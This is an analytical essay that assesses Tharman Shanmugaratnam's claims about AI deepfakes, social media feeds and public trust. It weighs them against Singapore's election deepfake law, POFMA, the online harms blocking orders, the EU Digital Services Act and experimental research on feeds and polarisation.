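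Political campaigns may also lose trust simply by using AI. A party could persuade voters on housing and still leave them feeling manipulated. Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions after they use a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that this doesn't show whether people regard such outreach as legitimate, and they designed an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to find out.

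Tharman's view that trust is hard to repair has some support. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a research review, concludes that corrections often fail to fully restore people's trust once they have taken a belief from AI-generated political misinformation. This finding is about individuals, however, while his claim at Davos was about whole societies.

How much harm a deepfake does probably depends largely on whether people have somewhere to check it. Sudan is at war and its people have little trust in institutions, while Singaporeans are better placed to check. Soon and Wihardja (2026), in *How Indonesia and Singapore handle information pressure*, write that audiences in Indonesia and Singapore turn to established media for credible information when the stakes are high, even as they get more of their politics from fast, visual posts by online creators. If low trust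 comes first, as Tharman says, the same deepfake should do more harm in Khartoum than in Singapore. Nobody seems to have run that comparison. Researchers would need to follow the same people over several years, recording the false content they saw and their confidence in elections.

### Halimah Yacob and the election law

A political deepfake also appeared in Singapore in April 2025, when a pre-election video showed former president Halimah Yacob criticising the government. She was a clever choice because Singaporeans expect a former president to stay above party politics, so her criticism would seem to come from someone who wasn't seeking votes. There is no public measure of how many viewers believed the video or changed their vote because of it.

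By then Singapore had one of the tools that Tharman had said democracies lacked. Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act in October 2024, less than five months after his first Asia Tech x speech. It bans online election advertising that uses digitally made or altered content to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The ban covers content that flatters a candidate as well as content that damages one. It applies from the day the president issues the writ of election until polling closes. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order people and platforms to take the content down, and a social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

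The law would not have covered the video of Halimah, because she was not a candidate. It would protect Tharman only if he stood for election again. It also excludes private messages, such as a fake forwarded to a family chat. Before the writ is issued, and for people who are not candidates, the government has to rely on other laws, mainly the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) of 2019, which lets ministers order the correction or removal of false statements.

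There is a case for keeping the ban this narrow. A candidate can quickly say whether a video is genuine, and a short campaign leaves little time to correct a fake. A year-round ban on fake videos of any public figure would also cover a good deal of satire. But anyone who wants to influence a Singaporean election with a deepfake now has a reason to fake a trusted figure who is not running.

### Teaching people to cope

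Tharman's other suggestion in 2024 was education, and the evidence for it is fairly encouraging. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. Some participants read about the usual signs of a deepfake or saw them demonstrated, while others played a game, practised with feedback or learned how AI makes the images. The lessons improved people's ability to tell fake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points.

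More important for his argument, the lessons did not reduce participants' trust in real images. Teaching people to suspect everything would create the doubt he worries about.

They dealt with still images, though, and the visible signs will fade as the software improves. They would also be little use against a chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that even a brief lesson about AI gives people some protection against this kind of chatbot. Such a lesson might be easier to teach to children, since they would not have to catch each false claim.

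## The 2025 speech on social cohesion and his proposals for online media

In his AI speeches, Tharman said that social media was helping to erode trust, but he did not explain how. He explained how in *More Than A Quilt* (Tharman Shanmugaratnam, 2025), a speech he gave on 24 June 2025 at the International Conference on Cohesive Societies, a Singapore conference on race, religion and identity. The speech was mainly about social cohesion, the willingness of people from different groups to trust one another and live and act together.

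Tharman said that if the software that ranks what each user sees regularly gives people stories that agree with their views, those views grow stronger and more partisan. He contrasted this with an ordinary consumer product, which meets a preference without changing it. In his account, platforms also depend on advertising and so need attention, which negative messages are good at attracting. Citizens who receive different stories then lose "a shared framework of facts", and can no longer argue about what to do because they disagree about what has happened. He called the competition between platforms a "treadmill" that no company can easily step off.

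Tharman blamed both agreement and negativity in online feeds, but these are separate claims. A feed that showed a reader only views she shared would be pleasant but rather dull, so one built to hold her attention is more likely to show her the most infuriating thing the other side did that day. The evidence for the two claims also differs a good deal.

### The other causes

Technology was only part of his explanation. He put failed immigration policy first, especially in parts of Europe where large numbers of people arrived quickly and governments did little to integrate them. He also described people in rich countries working, shopping, eating and even worshipping at home, so they seldom meet neighbours who disagree with them.

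Tharman returned to economic resentment throughout the speech. He cited a study by the polling firm Focaldata in the United States, Britain and six other European countries. The belief that minorities had better access to jobs than white people was the best predictor of a far-right vote, better than immigration itself. He took this to mean that culture and identity make an economic grievance more poisonous.

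He was right to blame several causes. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, compared 12 rich countries over four decades and found that hostility between supporters of different parties rose in six, most in the United States, and fell in the other six. People in all 12 countries use much the same platforms, so feeds alone can't explain the difference. They might still worsen hostility where other conditions are bad.

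He was less careful with his evidence that division is growing. He cited the Edelman Trust Barometer, a yearly survey by a public relations firm, as finding that over half of the people surveyed worldwide thought division in their country was the worst in living memory, and that just 20 per cent would accept a neighbour whose views differed from their own. These figures match the 2023 edition, which was more than two years old by then. In that edition, 53 per cent said their country was more divided than in the past, a weaker claim than the worst in living memory. The 20 per cent were those willing to live near someone who *strongly disagreed* with them, whereas Tharman mentioned only differing views.

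For the 2026 edition, Edelman surveyed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries and found them retreating into groups of like-minded people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Only 32 per cent thought the next generation would be better off. Edelman linked the retreat to economic uncertainty, fear and pessimism, which fits Tharman's economic explanation better than his technological one.

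### What happens when researchers change the feed

Tharman referred to "studies" on feeds without naming any. The largest direct test of his claim about agreement, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), did not support it. The researchers worked with Meta during the 2020 American presidential election. In an experiment with 23,377 users, they cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third in some people's feeds for three months. Those people saw less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable change in eight sets of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

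In a companion experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms but became no less polarised. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations, again with little effect on their opinions.

A serious objection to the two Meta experiments is that the company took emergency measures against misinformation around that election, so people in the comparison groups probably saw less of it than usual. The experiments also lasted only three months, which is short for someone who has used Facebook for ten years.

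The claim about negativity has stronger support. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed more than 105,000 versions of headlines from the website Upworthy and found that each additional negative word raised the rate of clicks by about 2.3 per cent. The effect is small, but ranking software can exploit such effects millions of times a day.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) then tested whether hostile posts change how people feel about their political opponents. They did not need X's permission, because the 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on the platform. For ten days during the 2024 American campaign, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes up for some users and down for others. Feelings towards the other party cooled by about two points on a 100-point scale when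 these posts moved up, and warmed by about the same amount when they moved down. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in American polarisation. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than two points does, but the experiment lasted only ten days.

In another experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues and started following conservative activists, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The persistence of these opinions gives some support to Tharman's later warning at Davos that damage can be hard to reverse, although neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

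Tharman probably put too much weight on feeds that show people views they already hold, or at least more than the evidence so far supports. His point about attention is stronger. All of these experiments took place in the United States, where voters were already deeply divided, so feeds may affect Singaporeans differently.

### The flood that was "coming"

In the same speech, Tharman predicted that AI search tools and chatbots might create "a flood of synthetic media of dubious provenance". Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI generates, whether deceptive or not. He said it was not yet prevalent, which seems fair for Singapore at the time. The country had held a general election the month before, and Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025) reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore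 had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes.

A year later, *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026), an investigation by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, identified about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, which had drawn more than 3 million views. According to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026), which reports more of the findings, at least 30 accounts posted over 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. More than 98 per cent of the videos were generated or altered with AI, and nearly 90 per cent were false or misleading.

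One of the videos falsely claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had begged China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass the country's port. Others blamed Malaysia's allegedly slow development on discrimination against its Chinese citizens. The accounts shared scripts, voices and faces and posted at similar times, so one producer could look like many independent women who agreed. TikTok closed two sample accounts after CNA contacted it.

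CNA had earlier analysed another batch of nearly 300 Chinese-language YouTube videos, most of which attacked Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, and the South China Morning Post carried the analysis. In late July, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) described deepfakes of the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. The videos had over a million views.

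Tharman's forecast was therefore right about the volume but wrong about the source. People running video accounts spread the material, and they didn't need chatbots or search tools to deliver it. "Flood" may also be too strong a word, since the TikTok videos averaged roughly 5,500 views each and experts thought bots might account for some of the YouTube views. CNA searched specifically for false videos, so its totals can't show how much of an ordinary Singaporean's feed they made up.

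The view counts also don't show whether anyone believed the videos. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University told CNA that the videos may not be meant to convince people, since a claim that people see often enough becomes familiar and can make them doubt the government's account. That is plausible and close to Tharman's worry, but nobody has measured whether these videos had that effect.

### Rules for platforms

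Tharman wanted civil society and the companies to help design regulation. "An unregulated media landscape will only see democracy gradually unravel," he said. His model was the European Union's Digital Services Act. He particularly praised it for tackling algorithmic amplification, in which ranking software shows some posts to many more people than would otherwise see them.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess whether their design, including the ranking software, creates systemic risks in areas such as elections, public debate, fundamental rights, health and the protection of children. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, such as changing the ranking. They must also pay for an independent audit, give approved researchers access to data, and offer users at least one feed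 not based on profiling them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Tharman made the Act sound a little stricter than it is. He said that it requires quick removal of hate speech, but it sets no fixed deadline and leaves the definition of illegal content to each country's law. Platforms that don't act promptly on reports of illegal content risk losing their protection from liability. Most disinformation is legal in Europe, and the Act requires platforms to manage the risk it poses but not to delete the posts.

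The Commission has been slow to enforce the part of the Act he liked best. It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against X, over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. A year earlier it had begun investigating whether TikTok let people manipulate its recommendations during Romania's presidential election. In January 2026 it widened its investigation of X's ranking system, and in February it provisionally found TikTok's design addictive. By then the largest platforms had been under these duties for more than two years, and none had paid a fine for amplifying disinformation.

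The feed experiments suggest that a right to an unprofiled feed will probably do little for polarisation, because people who received a chronological feed were no less hostile afterwards. Rules that push hateful posts down the feed might help, since doing this had an effect in the experiments, but somebody would have to decide which posts are hateful.

### Schools, housing and football courts

Most of Tharman's remedies were unrelated to online media. He called education the most powerful tool for integrating people, and wanted children from different backgrounds to stay together after class for sport, dance and music. He was proud of Singapore's public housing estates, where more than 75 per cent of the population lives and every block has an ethnic mix. He said countries that cannot rebuild their neighbourhoods can still provide libraries, pools and playing fields.

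There is reasonable evidence that contact between groups reduces prejudice, though the effect may be narrow. Mousa (2020) assigned Iraqi Christians displaced by war to football teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Those with Muslim teammates were more willing to train with Muslims months later, but hardly more willing to visit a restaurant in a mostly Muslim city. Playing futsal together may likewise build friendships among the players without doing much for relations between strangers.

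Tharman praised Denmark's efforts to replace what it called "ghettos" with mixed neighbourhoods. The example was awkward because, four months earlier, an adviser to the EU's highest court had concluded that the Danish law discriminated directly by ethnic origin, since the share of "non-Western" residents helped decide which estates had to lose public housing. Singapore's quotas can also disadvantage minority owners, who may have to sell to another member of the same minority and so have fewer potential buyers.

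### Who decides what is false

Tharman said that Singapore did "essentially the same" as the EU in holding platforms accountable and having hate speech removed quickly. He did not mention POFMA, the law on online falsehoods. He was in Cabinet when Parliament passed it in 2019, but the speech does not show whether he supports how ministers have used it since.

Under POFMA, any minister can act against a false statement of fact if they consider it in the public interest to do so. Ministers usually issue a correction direction, which leaves the post online but requires the person who made it to add a notice with the government's version. They can also order the post's removal or make platforms carry corrections. Anyone who objects must first ask the minister to reconsider and can then appeal to the High Court. The Act covers statements of fact, not opinions, though people often disagree about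 which is which.

Critics object that a minister can rule on a claim about that minister's own policies before any court has looked at it. The government argues that speed matters because a falsehood can reach hundreds of thousands of people in hours. Ministers also point out that a corrected post stays online for readers to judge.

The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026) complains instead that ministers did not use POFMA against the AI videos about Wong. In 2019 ministers told Parliament that the law's main targets were large platforms, bots, fake accounts and foreign operations. According to official figures cited in the article, they had since used it in 89 cases and issued 143 correction directions. The site says the overwhelming majority of cases concerned politicians, independent media and activists. The Online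 Citizen is hardly neutral, as ministers have used POFMA against it several times. But its complaint deserves an answer, because the videos were much closer to the targets ministers described in 2019 than a local activist's blog post is.

Teo answered that YouTube had already removed most of the accounts and that Singaporeans would see that the claims were invented. She admitted that similar videos had returned. A correction order to an anonymous channel abroad might achieve little, though POFMA also lets ministers direct the platform itself. In a question published by the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026), Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are obviously fake. It is hard to know what seems obvious to an 80-year-old who gets all her news from Mandarin videos. Ang (2026), in *The Trouble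 When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn't*, pointed to the same gap between the language of the videos and that of the fact-checkers.

### The 14 blocked posts

The government was firmer when the subject was race. On 6 June 2026 it announced that the police had ordered Google, Meta and X to block 14 posts in Singapore. The police used the Online Criminal Harms Act, the same law used for the earlier directive to Meta on scams. The Act applies to content connected with listed crimes and does not require a minister to find a statement false.

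According to AsiaOne's *Videos targeting Indian community 'undermine the very basis of our society'* (2026), the posts claimed that Indians were overrunning Singapore, that its multiracial policy was a "facade" to please the West, and that ethnic Indian politicians would favour Indian immigrants. The pictures included crowds in Little India, probably on the migrant workers' day off, and Indian worshippers on Pagoda Street. Aqil Hamzah's *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space* (2026) also describes selective use of such footage, which can mislead without AI.

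In *Doorstop by Mr Edwin Tong* (2026), the law minister said that the posts came from abroad and tried to divide Singaporeans by race, but that there was no evidence of a campaign by any government. A reporter asked whether blocking posts that few people had seen would only draw attention to them. Tong replied, "It's not just about traction", and gave no figures. A week later, The Star's *Anti-Indian posts on Singapore* (2026) described social media pages that mixed divisive stories with clickbait, which fits Tharman's view that hostility attracts attention.

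Blocking seems defensible for material that stirs up hatred against migrant workers, but it is harder to defend for the claim that Singapore owes its stability to its Chinese majority, which is ugly but also a political opinion. Singaporeans who want to know what the police chose to block have to rely on official summaries, because they can no longer open the posts.

The orders also had limited reach. A member of Parliament asked whether the government had sent any to the platform where the content first appeared, which investigators thought was based in China. In MHA's *Enforcement of online harms legislation's orders on non-English overseas platforms* (2026), the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, answered only that "a number of platforms" used by many Singaporeans had received orders and complied. He added that the Act covers AI-generated content in any language.

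### Paying for trusted news

Tharman also wanted established media to win back trust by being accurate and transparent, clearly separating news from opinion, and publishing different perspectives in their opinion pages. He said he did not promote Singapore's media as a model for the world, but was glad that they remained by far the largest source of news there, because this preserved a common set of facts.

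The government has gone further by funding public service media. Mothership's *Henry Kwek urges govt to 'adequately' fund public media* (2026) reports that ruling-party MP Henry Kwek called The Straits Times, CNA, Lianhe Zaobao and The Business Times the country's "trust infrastructure". Josephine Teo agreed in the budget debate on 2 March that public service media were central to countering AI-driven disinformation, according to Marketing-Interactive's *SG reinforces public service media as trusted platform amid AI misinformation* (2026). The Online Citizen's *Josephine Teo touts state-funded media as bulwark against misinformation* (2026) reports that CNA was setting up a digital verification team, and that time ran out before members from either side could question Teo.

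An outlet that depends on the state for money may hesitate to investigate it, and Reporters Without Borders ranked Singapore 123rd of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. In the government's favour, Lianhe Zaobao first reported the fake videos about Wong, and CNA showed how many there were. Even Fadli Fawzi, an opposition MP, relied on the Zaobao report in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy* (2026). But these newsrooms would find it harder to expose a false claim by a minister than foreign lies about the prime minister, and doing so matters more for the shared facts that Tharman wants to protect.

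### From false posts to the way they spread

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, compiled a dataset of laws on online falsehoods for *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025). In November 2026, he argued in *Why policing truth is no longer enough* (Chesterman, 2026) that judging individual claims no longer suffices. He described a photograph of a crocodile in Pandan Reservoir, sent in that August. The national water agency ran it through several AI-detection tools, got inconclusive results, suspended water activities and searched for the animal. The picture turned out to be AI-generated, and prosecutors charged a man over it. Chesterman wrote that fact-checking and labels on AI content can only do so much, and that governments have therefore begun to look at how harmful material spreads and what helps it do so.

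This is close to what Tharman admired in the European law, and it would be a change for Singapore, where POFMA and the blocking orders mostly deal with one statement or post at a time. The crocodile is an odd example for it, though, because the authorities closed a reservoir after one picture reached them, and no ranking software had to promote the picture for that to happen.

Regulating how posts spread could also give officials more influence over speech than POFMA does, and make that influence harder to see. People who receive a correction order know about it and can appeal, but they may never find out that a platform has ranked their posts lower. If Singapore copies from the Digital Services Act, it should begin with independent audits and data access for researchers.
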